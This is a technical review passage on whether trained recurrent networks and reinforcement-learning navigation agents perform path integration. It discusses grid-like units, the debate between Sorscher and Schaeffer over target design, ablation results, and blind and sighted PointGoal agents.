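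If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, the similarity between the target activity at two locations depends only on the displacement between them. The most useful patterns are then waves that form parallel stripes across the floor. How useful each wave is depends on how strongly the target activity varies at the wave's spatial frequency, which the Fourier transform measures.

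Suppose each place cell has a centre of excitation and a wider surround of inhibition. Its activity is one Gaussian bump of height α_E and width σ_E minus another of height α_I and width σ_I. In two dimensions, its Fourier transform is:

$$\tilde p(k) \propto \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

Here k is the spatial frequency, and stripes of that frequency are 2π/k apart. The square of this expression gives the power, and the waves with the most power dominate the hidden units.

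For example, if the centre and surround have widths of 12 cm and 24 cm, and the centre is four times as high, the two terms cancel at k = 0, so uniform activity has no power. The power peaks for stripes 78 cm apart, and because the place cells are round, stripes in every direction have equal power. If the centre and surround have the same height, with the same widths as before, the surround has four times the volume of the centre. Uniform activity then has about 100 times the power of the best stripes, and the theory predicts no lattice.

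Stripes of equal spacing can combine into many patterns. Three sets 120° apart make a hexagonal lattice, as in Gao and colleagues' proof, with about 91 cm between neighbouring peaks in the example. Sorscher and colleagues found that networks favour this combination when their units cannot have negative activity. One way to see why is to compare the peaks and troughs. If each set of stripes is a wave running from −1 to 1, the three sets add up to peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, while two sets at right angles, which make a square lattice, add up to peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Cutting off negative values therefore removes less of the hexagonal pattern.

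Sorscher and colleagues checked the predictions in three types of network: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM like Banino's, and a feedforward network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. All three developed square grids when the targets were broad and had no surround, irregular patterns when the targets had a surround, and hexagonal grids when the units also had to be non-negative. Because the feedforward network developed the same patterns, a grid does not prove that a network performs path integration. Li, Deng and Wang's *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) similarly reports grid-like behaviour in navigation networks that use only vision, and in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

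Reports of grid-like units need a comparison with chance. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores than maps of smoothed random noise. Banino and colleagues had used a different baseline, made by shuffling the patches of activity in each unit's map, and a quarter of the units scored well above it.

The experiments also show that grid quality and integration accuracy are separate. Requiring non-negative activity raised the average grid score at every strength of weight decay (a penalty on large recurrent weights), but networks could integrate accurately inside the training box with or without this requirement. Stronger weight decay made the networks more accurate outside that box, up to the point where training failed. In Banino's network, by contrast, activity usually stopped changing when the simulated animal walked past where a wall had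 been.

### The dispute over design choices

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that researchers had built the grid pattern into the training target. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation function, training method and form of the target. They counted a network as accurate if its position error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above a threshold. Most networks were accurate, but few had such a unit, even though the search concentrated on settings known to produce grids.

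The form of the target made the largest difference:

- **Coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps:** The networks learned to integrate but did not develop grids.
- **The difference of two softmaxes:** Grids appeared, but modest changes in the width of the bumps could make them disappear.
- **The difference of two Gaussians of equal height:** No grids appeared, as the theory predicts.
- **Place cells with varied widths and several active locations each:** The networks were as accurate as those with uniform place cells, but had no grids.

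The equal-height target matters because the earlier papers by Sorscher's group described it, but their code subtracted one softmax from another. When the centres are evenly spread, each softmax gives its bump the same total volume, so in the worked example the centre is four times as high as the surround. The result for varied place cells weakens the link to biology, because real place cells differ in size and often fire in several places.

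Schaeffer and colleagues also found that grid spacing grew with the width of the target's bumps, so the spacing reflects a number that the researcher chose. Almost every network developed a single spacing, whereas animals have several modules whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4.

Schaeffer and colleagues found neither square nor hexagonal lattices in two cases where earlier studies had found lattices. Cueva and Wei had found them using coordinates as targets, and Sorscher and colleagues had found square grids using broad targets with no surround. Cueva and Wei's internal noise and penalty on activity may explain the first difference, since Schaeffer and colleagues list neither among the settings they searched.

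In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues disputed the claim that grids are more fragile than earlier work had reported, and reassessed the critics' analyses and simulations using the published theory. The theory explains some of the failures, because it requires a surround for hexagonal grids. It has more difficulty explaining why, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, most networks had no lattice even within the range of settings where it predicts one. When they searched that range densely, only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two runs with its settings but different random seeds had poor scores.

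In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) again argue that trained networks almost always integrate but almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them by other means. Their *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concludes that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

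Much of the disagreement is about whether a centre-surround target is a reasonable biological assumption or builds the grid pattern into the training. This matters more for explaining the brain than for deciding whether an artificial agent integrates, because both groups trained networks that integrate accurately without hexagonal grids. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* also integrates accurately, and it has no grid cells.

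### Removing units to see which ones matter

Grid-like units in a simple recurrent network feed back into the hidden state, unlike those in Banino's linear layer, so they could take part in the integration. Schøyen and colleagues tested this by removing units from a network of Sorscher's type with 4,096 recurrent units. They had trained it on three simulated environments that had the same shape but different arrangements of place cells.

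Grouping the units by their patterns of activity revealed 604 band-like units whose joint activity formed a torus, as it does in real grid cells. Only 56 of these were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

Schøyen and colleagues removed a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, including those from the velocity input. This silenced the unit because the units had no noise or bias. They removed units ten at a time and measured the position error at the end of 20-step paths, repeating the procedure 30 times.

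Removing units with high grid scores raised the error about as much as removing units at random, while removing band-like units raised it faster. Removing 50 band-like units left the torus intact but less distinct. Removing 200 broke it down, and the network could barely integrate.

If a unit helps to update the position estimate, removing it should cause an error at each step, and these errors should accumulate. But when the grid-like units were removed, the error stayed nearly constant along the path. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that these units may instead help to convert the hidden state into place-cell activity, as Sorscher's theory predicts.

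This is good evidence about one network, but it depends on how the units were grouped. Ranking units by grid score and taking the top 604 always fills the group, even if the lowest-ranked units in it have poor grids. Schøyen and colleagues also found that two small groups of units active near the walls substantially affected the error, so the band-like units were not the only important ones.

Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Not so griddy*, obtained a different result with similar networks trained in a single environment. Removing the units with the highest grid scores raised the error significantly more than removing random units, and so did removing units with high band or border scores. Many of the best band and border units in these networks also have some grid structure, so removing one class may damage another.

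In their main experiment, Redman and colleagues trained networks to track two agents at once from the speed and direction of both. The target was the sum of the place-cell activity for the two positions. Nearly half of the test paths had a typical error below 10 cm. These networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than networks that tracked one agent, and there was no evidence of a torus in the dual-agent networks' activity. Removing any one class of unit also affected them less, although they remained slightly more sensitive to losing border and band units.

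Networks trained on two agents could track a single agent with an error below 10 cm without further training, while networks trained on one agent had an error of about 1 m when tracking two. The weaker grids in the two-agent networks were therefore not a sign of poorer integration, and these networks had the more flexible representation.

Redman and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A one-agent network of half the size did not develop the same patterns, and the two-agent network still had lower grid scores with the usual weight decay. But the target changed along with the task, so the experiment does not show which of them weakened the grids.

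### What follows from finding a grid-like unit

If a network receives only its starting position and its velocity, a unit with a stable grid across the floor is evidence that the network integrates, because without integration the unit could not keep becoming active at the same places along different routes. The hexagonal shape adds no further evidence, since a unit with one stable active location or a stable irregular pattern would support the same conclusion. A test beyond the training walls, such as the one Sorscher and colleagues ran, also rules out the possibility that velocity changes near the walls help the network track its position.

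If the network also receives images or its current position, a grid-like unit is much weaker evidence of path integration, because the feedforward networks develop such units from their current input alone. One way to test an agent that sees is to withhold vision after the start and measure how quickly its position error grows.

To show that a unit takes part in the integration, a study must find that the unit connects back to the hidden state and that removing it causes an error that accumulates. Banino's units do not connect back to the hidden state. For units in simple recurrent networks, the evidence on whether removal causes an accumulating error is mixed.

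The lack of grid-like units is only weak evidence that an agent does not integrate. An agent trained only by reward is not trained to reproduce centre-surround place cells, so Sorscher's theory gives no particular reason to expect hexagonal units in it, even if it tracks its own movements accurately.

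## Do blind agents that form maps integrate their own movement?

The networks that developed grid-like units were trained with position, in some form, as the target. An agent that learns only from rewards has no such target. The best-known example is the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues, which finds its way through unfamiliar houses. The simulator supplies its position and heading at every step, so it does not have to integrate its movements, but it does have to build up a memory of where the obstacles are.

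### What the agent receives

The task is PointGoal navigation. The simulator places the agent at a random spot in a scanned building and gives it the coordinates of a goal relative to that spot. The agent has at most 2,000 steps to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. Its movements and sensor readings are noise-free.

The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. The appendix to the paper lists five inputs at each step:

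- the goal's coordinates relative to the start, which stay the same throughout the episode
- the GPS reading, which is the agent's current position relative to the start
- the compass reading, which is its current heading relative to its first heading
- its distance from the goal, capped at 0.5 m
- its previous action

Wijmans and colleagues added the capped distance because the agent did not otherwise learn to stop reliably, even though it had its exact position.

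With these inputs, the agent can work out the direction and distance of the goal in a single step. If the goal is at g, the agent is at p_t and its heading is θ_t, the goal's location relative to the agent's body is:

$$R(-\theta_t)\,(g - p_t)$$

Here R(−θ_t) rotates the vector by the negative of the heading. If the goal is at (6, 4) and the agent is at (3, 4) with a heading of 90°, the difference is (3, 0). The rotation turns it into (0, −3), so the goal is 3 m to the agent's right. The formula uses nothing from earlier steps, so a network without memory could compute it. Drift cannot build up either, because each reading is exact.

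The paper compares its agents with blind mole rats, which track their location by path integration. The agents also lack sight, but they are given their location rather than having to work it out from their own movement. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing earlier work, where they describe their agents as learning to map "when given location".

### Reaching the goal without sight

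The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. Its reward depended on how much closer each step brought it to the goal along the shortest walkable route, with a bonus for stopping in the right place and a small penalty for every step. The test used 1,008 episodes in 18 new scenes, with goals 1.2 to 30 m away. In every episode the shortest route was at least 10% longer than the straight line, so the agent could not walk straight to the goal.

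It reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. For a single episode, SPL is:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = S\cdot\frac{d}{\max(d,\,l)}$$

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route, and l is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest route is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m to the goal, it scores 0.625. The formula in the paper's appendix has "min" where this one has "max", which must be a misprint because every success would then score at least 1. Failures count as zero, so the average efficiency of the successful episodes was higher than the SPL, at about 66%.

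The Bug algorithm, a hand-written method, gives an idea of how useful an exact position is by itself. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it can continue. Wijmans and colleagues also told their version at each wall whether left or right was the better choice. It reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46%. Reaching the goal therefore requires little more than knowing one's position and following walls, and the learned agent's advantage is its shorter paths. Some of that advantage may come from regularities across buildings, which the network can store in its weights, rather than from memory of the current building. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, had a similar success rate of 94.0% but an SPL of 83.0%.

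The blind agent also follows walls, spending most of an episode close to one, although its reward favours short paths. It seems to do this because it does not know the layout. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls. These agents always succeeded in that building but never in a new one.

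### How the agent can tell that it has hit something

The agent has no touch sensor, but it can infer a collision by comparing what it did with what happened. A forward action should change its position by 0.25 m. If the previous action was "forward" and the position changed by less, something was in the way:

$$a_{t-1} = \text{forward} \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| < 0.25\ \text{m}$$

The agent receives its current position and previous action as inputs, but it must remember its earlier position. Calculating one movement from two positions is the reverse of path integration.

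Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the agent's hidden state whether its last action had caused a collision, and the classifier was right 98% of the time. Ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. When the researchers plotted these ten numbers in two dimensions, the steps formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps, and two for turning. They compare the 98% with 50% for random guessing. Always guessing the more common outcome would score above 50% if collisions were much more or less common than free movement, but that could not explain the four clusters.

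The comparison works only if the action and the change in position belong to the same step. If the previous-action input is "forward" but the readings come from a turn, the position has not changed, so the turn looks like a blocked step. This is one way partial replay could produce false collisions.

In this simulator, however, a network could detect collisions without its previous action. Every turn changes the heading by 10° and every free step changes the position by 0.25 m. If the heading is unchanged and the position has changed by less than 0.25 m, the agent must have tried to move forward and failed. The classifier's accuracy does not show which method the network uses. One could test this by giving the network a false previous action with the correct position and heading, and checking whether the classifier then predicts a collision.

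### What the memory contains

To measure how far back the agent's memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues recomputed its hidden state at every step from only the last k observations, starting from all zeros. With k = 1, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept rising until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which it walks 89 m on average.

Each of those observations includes the agent's exact position, so the agent still has its location when its memory is shortened. With k = 1, it has its position, its heading and the goal, but it still fails. It must be missing other information about the episode, such as which ways it has already found blocked.

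The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate because shortening the memory puts the network in situations it never met in training. The agent appears to have started in the middle of a building and then taken actions it might not have chosen from there. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length, and these did better than the original agent with its memory cut to the same length. Even so, agents with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, did not match the agent with unlimited memory.

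#### Moving the memory to a second agent

The next experiment tested whether the memory helps an agent navigate. After the first agent had reached its goal, a second agent with the same architecture and inputs started with the first one's final hidden state. It had to travel either from the same start to the same goal or back from the goal to the start. The researchers trained the second agent separately, so this training could not influence what the first agent stored.

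On the trip from start to goal, the second agent had an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This 22-point difference overstates the value of the memory, because the second agent was tested only on episodes where the first had succeeded, and the first agent's average SPL on those was about 66%. Two controls allow a better comparison. In one, the second agent started with a hidden state of zeros. In the other, it started with the hidden state of an untrained network that had been moved along the trained agent's path. With the trained agent's memory, the second agent's SPL was 13 points higher than with either control, and its success rate was 4 points higher. The untrained network had received the same positions as the trained agent, so passing positions through an LSTM is not enough to make a useful memory.

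The memory was equally useful in both directions, and the second agent used it to skip the first agent's detours. In 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% of the first agent's paths contained at least one detour that formed a loop, with an average length of 8.2 m. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited. In the episodes where the first agent had been least efficient, the second was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the old path on the way to the goal, and 0.55 m on the way back. These short distances suggest that it mostly cut corners, but a memory of the old path alone would not show which corners were safe to cut.

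#### Decoding a map and past positions

Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the final hidden state, showing where an agent could walk within 2.5 m of the path. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true plans divided by the total area the two cover together. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained network on the same paths. If the predicted and true areas were the same size, about half of each would overlap at 32.5% and about a fifth at 12.5%.

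The map is therefore rough, and part of it comes from the decoder. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because it had learned from other buildings that walls tend to come in pairs. But a decoder of the same design was also used on the untrained network, so the difference between the scores reflects what the trained agent had stored.

Other decoders estimated the agent's past positions relative to its current one. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given hidden states from unrelated episodes. The errors were larger for positions on a detour, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets parts of its path that did not help it reach the goal. Such forgetting would also help explain why the second agent skipped the detours.

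The network can obtain its displacement over the last 100 steps by subtracting a stored GPS reading from the current one, which is easier than adding up its last 100 movements and gives the same result. Accurate decoding of past positions is evidence that the network remembers positions the simulator supplied, but it doesn't show whether the network can calculate them.

### Steering with the position sensor switched off

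One experiment in the appendix comes much closer to path integration. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent that started with the first one's memory but received zeros in place of the GPS and compass readings, so it could work out how it had moved only from its previous actions. They also changed the reward, in part to encourage the agent to face along the shortest route, because it started the return trip facing almost exactly the wrong way and had trouble learning to turn round.

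This agent often completed routes of up to about 5 m but did less well on longer ones. The return trip was easier because turning around and walking forward brought the agent closer to its goal, whereas its initial heading on the outward trip did not indicate which way to go.

To stop in the right place, an agent must track distance in some form. The target zone is 0.4 m across and each step is 0.25 m, so on a straight approach through the centre, no more than two stopping points fall inside the zone. An agent that has to walk 5 m must take 20 steps, give or take about one. With no reading of its position, it can do this only by updating its hidden state as it acts.

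Whether this is path integration depends on what the network updates. It might maintain an estimate of the agent's position that would remain correct after any sequence of movements, or it might derive a route from the inherited memory and track how much of it the agent has completed. Both would produce the same behaviour as long as the agent stays on the route. One could distinguish them by imposing a few extra steps and turns and seeing whether the agent corrects for them. Wijmans and colleagues measured how well the agent navigated without its sensor, but did not decode its position in these runs.

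Collisions are a particular problem in this setting because the previous-action input is "forward" whether or not the body moved, and the agent no longer has readings to compare it with. A single fully blocked step leaves the agent 0.25 m behind where its actions imply, which is more than the 0.2 m tolerance. Longer routes offer more chances for collisions, which may be one reason performance falls with distance.

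The result shows that an LSTM of this type, trained without the sensor, can learn to steer over short distances by its own actions. The original agent had accurate sensor readings throughout its training, so it would have gained little from learning this.

### A mixed result for agents with depth cameras

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for maps in the memory of an agent that had a depth camera as well as the position sensor. They could not repeat the memory transplant because this agent already took nearly the shortest path, so a second agent could improve on it by almost nothing. They did train a map decoder, but its results depended on the measure used.

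| Measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on open floor and the accuracy on everything else. A decoder that gave every location the same label would score 50%, so the untrained network's memory contained very little information about the layout. Its high overlap probably reflects how much of the area belonged to one class. On this reading, the trained agent did store something about the layout, but less than one might expect from an agent that can see it. Wijmans and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A camera may make the task easy enough to solve without building a map, or the agent may store a sparser representation and fill in the details from what it sees.

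### Agents trained without the position sensor

An agent has to estimate its position if the simulator does not supply it, and this is hard to learn from rewards. Datta and colleagues trained an agent with only images and its previous action as input, and it came close to its goals but stopped in the wrong place. Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021), in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, found the same pattern with five times as much training, and then tried to fix the problem.

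Their agent had a depth camera, its previous action and a two-layer LSTM, and it trained for 300 million steps. They made three changes to the training:

1. They added tracking targets. Separate outputs had to predict the agent's position and heading from the LSTM's output, and the movement between one image and the next from the images. The policy received the predicted position.
2. They let the agent use the GPS+Compass sensor during training, at a price.
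3. They gave a larger reward for stopping near the centre of the target zone.

The second change uses an information bottleneck. The position reading G reaches the policy only through a random vector Z, whose distribution also depends on the LSTM's output S. The training objective is:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid G,S)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\big]$$

J_PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning objective. The second term is a penalty that grows as the distribution of Z moves away from standard random noise, N(0, I), which carries no information. The factor β, usually 10, scales the penalty. The agent therefore benefits from the sensor only when the reading improves J_PPO by more than the penalty. In testing, Z is pure noise, so the agent must rely on its own estimate.

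The following results are for movement and images without noise. They are not directly comparable with the blind agent's results because the success radius was 0.36 m and each turn was 30°.

| Agent without GPS+Compass in testing | Success | SPL | Soft-SPL | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewards alone | 11.5% | 11.0% | 68.3% | 1.99 m |
| Datta and colleagues, with a separate movement module | 53.5% | 50.8% | 81.3% | 0.96 m |
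| Grande and colleagues, with all three changes | 75.1% | 68.9% | 78.6% | 0.73 m |

The agent trained on rewards alone had the information it needed to integrate its movement, since each action always had the same effect unless the agent hit something. Its soft-SPL, which gives credit for ending up nearby, shows that it had learned to travel towards the goal, but it had not learned to track its position well enough to stop there.

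Most of the improvement came from the tracking targets. In shorter training runs, agents with these targets but no bottleneck had an SPL more than 45 points higher than agents with the bottleneck but no targets. The bottleneck mainly sped up learning, saving 10 to 20 million steps. Grande and colleagues suggest that navigation and tracking interfere with each other when an agent learns them together. Good navigation depends on good tracking, but each improvement in navigation takes the agent along new routes, where its tracking is worse.

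These results suggest that a reward for reaching the goal is a weak incentive to integrate accurately, at least over 300 million training steps. The blind agent trained for almost seven times as long, so longer training might have led to a different result. Even the improved agent may not have relied on path integration alone, because it could also use its camera to recognise places it had visited before.

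Noise makes the task much harder. With realistic noise in movement and images, the agent trained on rewards alone succeeded in 3.9% of episodes and the improved agent in 26.7%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* reports that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% under ideal conditions to 0.3% with noise and no position sensor. Adding visual odometry, which integrates movement outside the policy network, raised it to 71.7%.

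*Learning with a Mole* (2023) uses blindness as a training method. A sighted agent explores and builds a memory, which a blind auxiliary agent then has to use to reach a point 3 to 5 m away. The blind agent's only other information about its progress is its previous action, so it is in much the same position as the agent with the zeroed sensor, and the distances are similar. However, the main navigation scores are for the sighted agent, so they do not measure how accurately the blind one tracks its movement.

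Later research has mostly studied other kinds of agent. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analysed 262 episodes with a fast-moving physical robot. According to Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, they found evidence that the agent had learned realistic dynamics and used them for open-loop forecasting, predicting how it would move without waiting for new sensor readings. Such forecasts could supply the movement estimates for path integration, although a robot that can see can keep correcting them by sight. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) examines whether a recurrent agent that sees only 3 × 3 cells develops a metric representation of its maze, and compares the agent's hidden states with the shapes of its paths.

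Other researchers change the network to make spatial memory easier. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a modified recurrent unit. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) builds path integration into a model that learns maps, and reports more accurate positions where different places look alike. This result shows that path integration is useful for mapping. Because the researchers built it in, the result does not show that an agent would learn it from rewards.

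None of these studies retrains the original blind agent without the simulator's running total. A direct test would give the agent only the change in position and heading at each step, leave out the capped distance from the goal, and keep everything else the same. The agent would then have to add up these changes itself, and a position decoder could measure how its error grows over the hundreds of steps its memory is known to span.

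## Do agents that can see still rely on self-motion signals?

A sighted agent can correct drift by using a recognisable view to locate itself, however much error its path integration has accumulated. Between such views, it may face a blank wall or a corridor that looks like several others, and then it has only its last position estimate and its movement since. It can use self-motion signals to update that estimate until another recognisable view lets it correct the error. In robotics, the Kalman filter formalises this cycle as a prediction step followed by a correction step. Banino's agent similarly received velocities at every step and position estimates from the image only occasionally.

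Self-motion signals can also help when a view is clear but ambiguous. Suppose two rooms look identical and lie 10 m apart. From sight alone, the agent can tell where it is within a room but not which room it is in. A position estimate based on self-motion, with an error of 1 m, is accurate enough to identify the room, and the view then locates the agent more precisely within it.

A network that receives both visual and self-motion signals might not learn to combine them, since it could ignore its velocity and recognise places by sight. The clearest test is to remove or corrupt one signal and observe the effect, but most studies of agents that can see have changed several things at once.

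### Early evidence from maze agents

For example, Mirowski and colleagues reported position decoding in 2016 for agents with different inputs. The simplest agents received only the camera image and had either no memory or an LSTM. The more elaborate agents also received their velocity, previous action and previous reward, and had a second LSTM layer. The velocity and previous action went straight to that second layer, which fed the policy and supplied the hidden states for the decoder. Most of the more elaborate agents also had extra training tasks, such as predicting depth.

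The table gives the decoding accuracy, in per cent, for the single highest-scoring agent of each type.

| Maze | Image only, no memory | Image only, LSTM | Extra inputs, second layer and depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped | 42.2 | 87.8 | 62.3 |
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3 | 88.6 | 95.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6 | 80.4 | 94.0 |
| Small, changing goal | 51.8 | 51.1 | 85.5 |
| Large, changing goal | 30.0 | 33.4 | 72.4 |

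In the mazes with changing goals, adding an LSTM to the image-only agent made almost no difference to decoding, while the more elaborate agent scored 34 and 39 points higher than the plain LSTM agent. The velocity and previous-action inputs may not explain this gain, because the second layer and the depth task were added at the same time. The depth-predicting agents also trained without the cap on rewards that the simpler agents had.

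Another comparison by Mirowski and colleagues suggests that the extra inputs did not cause the improvement in position decoding. They trained an agent with the extra inputs and second layer but no extra tasks, and measured the area under its learning curve, which reflects how fast it learned and how well it scored. In the small and large mazes with changing goals, this agent reached 45.5 and 37.0, against 46.6 and 37.5 for the plain LSTM. Adding depth prediction raised the figures to 71.1 and 82.1. The extra inputs and second layer helped in the fixed-goal mazes, but without the depth task they did not improve learning in the changing-goal mazes, where decoding had improved most. The published decoding scores do not include this agent, so the effect of velocity on its position code remains unknown.

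Within an episode, the simulator moved the agent to a random place whenever it reached the goal. The decoder's estimate of the agent's position then became uncertain, and grew more certain again as the agent gathered observations. Velocity doesn't indicate where an agent has been placed, so the agent must have found its new starting position from what it saw. Velocity could still have helped the network relate one view to the next.

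One of the extra tasks was meant to encourage integration more directly. The agent had to detect whether it had returned to a place it had visited earlier, and the researchers computed the correct answers by integrating its velocity outside the network. In the large maze with changing goals, an agent with this task reached an F1 score of 0.83 (the maximum is 1, and both missed returns and false alarms lower the score). Yet the decoder identified this agent's location correctly only 51.0% of the time. An agent can apparently recognise a familiar place without representing which of the maze's 135 locations it is.

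### Navigating by sight alone

Many navigation tasks do not require path integration. In both fixed-goal mazes, Mirowski and colleagues' agent without memory reached the goal in all 100 test episodes. In the small one, agents of this type averaged 83% of an expert human's score. They also performed comparably to the plain LSTM in the mazes with changing goals, scoring 61 points against 65 in the small maze and 69 against 57 in the large one. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned a fixed response to each view or learned to follow walls.

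The lack of memory did slow later visits to the goal in the I-shaped maze, where the goal stayed in one arm for the whole episode. The agent without memory took 9.3 seconds to find the goal the first time and 9.0 seconds on later visits. The LSTM agent took 15.3 seconds the first time but only 3.2 seconds on later visits. It remembered which arm held the goal, which it could do without tracking its own position along the way.

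An agent can sometimes navigate by sight alone. To reach a visible landmark, it can turn until the landmark is centred in its view, then walk forward. If the goal has no landmark, the agent can use the angles between other landmarks. When two known landmarks appear 90° apart, the agent must be on the circle whose diameter is the line between them. A third landmark usually narrows the possibilities to one point. The agent could therefore return to a place by remembering the angles it saw there and moving until they match. This method does not use the agent's past movements, so drift cannot affect it, but it fails when too few landmarks are in view or when they look alike.

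Without velocity and previous-action inputs, a recurrent agent may still estimate its movement from successive views, so it doesn't necessarily navigate by recognition alone.

### Movement inferred from successive views

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that forages for food and water and avoids predators in an arena of 96 × 96 grid cells, of which it sees a 9 × 11 window. The agent also receives its inventory and bodily state, such as hunger and fatigue, but its listed inputs include neither velocity nor the previous action. The simulator generates a new arena for every episode, so the agent cannot learn in advance which view belongs to which place.

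Two successive views show how the agent moved, because a step of one cell shifts every fixed object in the window by one cell. The network also has partial information about its own actions. The policy computes the probability of each action from the hidden state, and the next update can use that same state. The only missing information is which action was sampled, and this adds little when one action is almost certain.

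Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained an additional output of the network to predict the agent's position relative to the start, using the true position as the target. They then fitted linear decoders to the network's hidden state, a vector of 512 numbers, to estimate the displacement between the agent's current position and its position some steps earlier or later. For up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, the decoders were more accurate than a baseline built from the agent's average displacement.

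When the researchers removed the position target, decoding fell to chance, so reward alone had not led the network to encode its position in a form these decoders could read. Similarly, Grande and colleagues found that tracking targets brought most of the improvement in their agent. Removing the position target also made the agent perform worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which fits the idea that tracking matters more when useful places stay out of sight for longer.

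The result does not show how much the agent relies on path integration and how much on correction from landmarks. The agent always starts at the centre of an arena of fixed size and orientation, so seeing an edge would let it work out how far it was from the start in one direction. A test that moved the edges, or kept the agent away from them, could show how much the network depends on them.

### Using self-motion only during training

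Self-motion can also shape a network that never receives it as an input. In *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation*, a visual model receives a sequence of ten images and learns to predict the next one. A separate recurrent network, already trained to path-integrate, receives the velocities for the same sequence and produces a place-cell code for the position relative to the sequence's start. The visual model has to predict this code as well. Its training loss is:

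$$L = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathrm{MSE}(\hat x_t, x_t) + \lambda\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

The first term is the error in the predicted image, and the second is the difference between the visual model's place-cell code and the integrator's. λ weights the second term. Training changes only the visual model, which works from images alone in testing.

The researchers compared models with and without the second term in three Minecraft environments. The term reduced the error of a position decoder by 14.1% in an environment with two identical-looking rooms, 5.1% in one with changing light and a moving minecart, and 16.0% in a landscape with a forest, a cave and a river. It reduced the error in the predicted image by 41.8% in the identical rooms and by about 14% in the other two environments.

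Self-motion signals improved position accuracy slightly more in the outdoor landscape than in the identical rooms, where the gain should be largest if these signals mainly resolve ambiguity. This may be partly because the sequences were short. An integrator that restarts every ten steps can track the recent path, but it cannot determine which room the agent entered long before.

The form of the self-motion signal also mattered. Simple velocity inputs improved image prediction about as much as the full method, reducing prediction error by 43.0%, 14.4% and 12.7%. But they increased position error in some environments, as did a constraint from a more conventional integrator. The full method's integrator, which used spiking units, was only slightly more accurate than the conventional one in tests in these environments. Integration accuracy alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why the spiking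 integrator helped in every environment and the conventional one did not.

In a further test, a four-legged robot had to identify the nearest of several landmarks by comparing its current hidden state with stored ones, then follow a stored route to it. It succeeded in nine of ten trials with the constraint and four of ten without it. The size of the difference is quite uncertain with so few trials, and the task tests place recognition more than path integration. The visual model also uses self-attention over earlier parts of the sequence, whereas a recurrent agent updates its state step by step. These results support using self-motion as a source of training targets, and the model trained this way did not need the signal afterwards.

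### Aligning earlier views with the present one

A robot with a forward-facing camera has a use for self-motion even when another system supplies its position. It must remember obstacles that have left its view, and their direction and distance change whenever it moves. If an obstacle is at **p** relative to the robot, and the robot moves by **d** and then turns by Δθ, the obstacle's new relative position is:

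$$\mathbf{p}' = R(-\Delta\theta)\,(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{d})$$

If one pillar is 2 m ahead of a robot and another is 4 m ahead, a 90° left turn puts them 2 m and 4 m to its right. In (forward, left) coordinates, the first moves from (2, 0) to (0, −2) and the second from (4, 0) to (0, −4). The same turn changes the second pillar's stored position by twice as much, so the network has to multiply its stored values by something that depends on the movement, rather than add a fixed amount to them.

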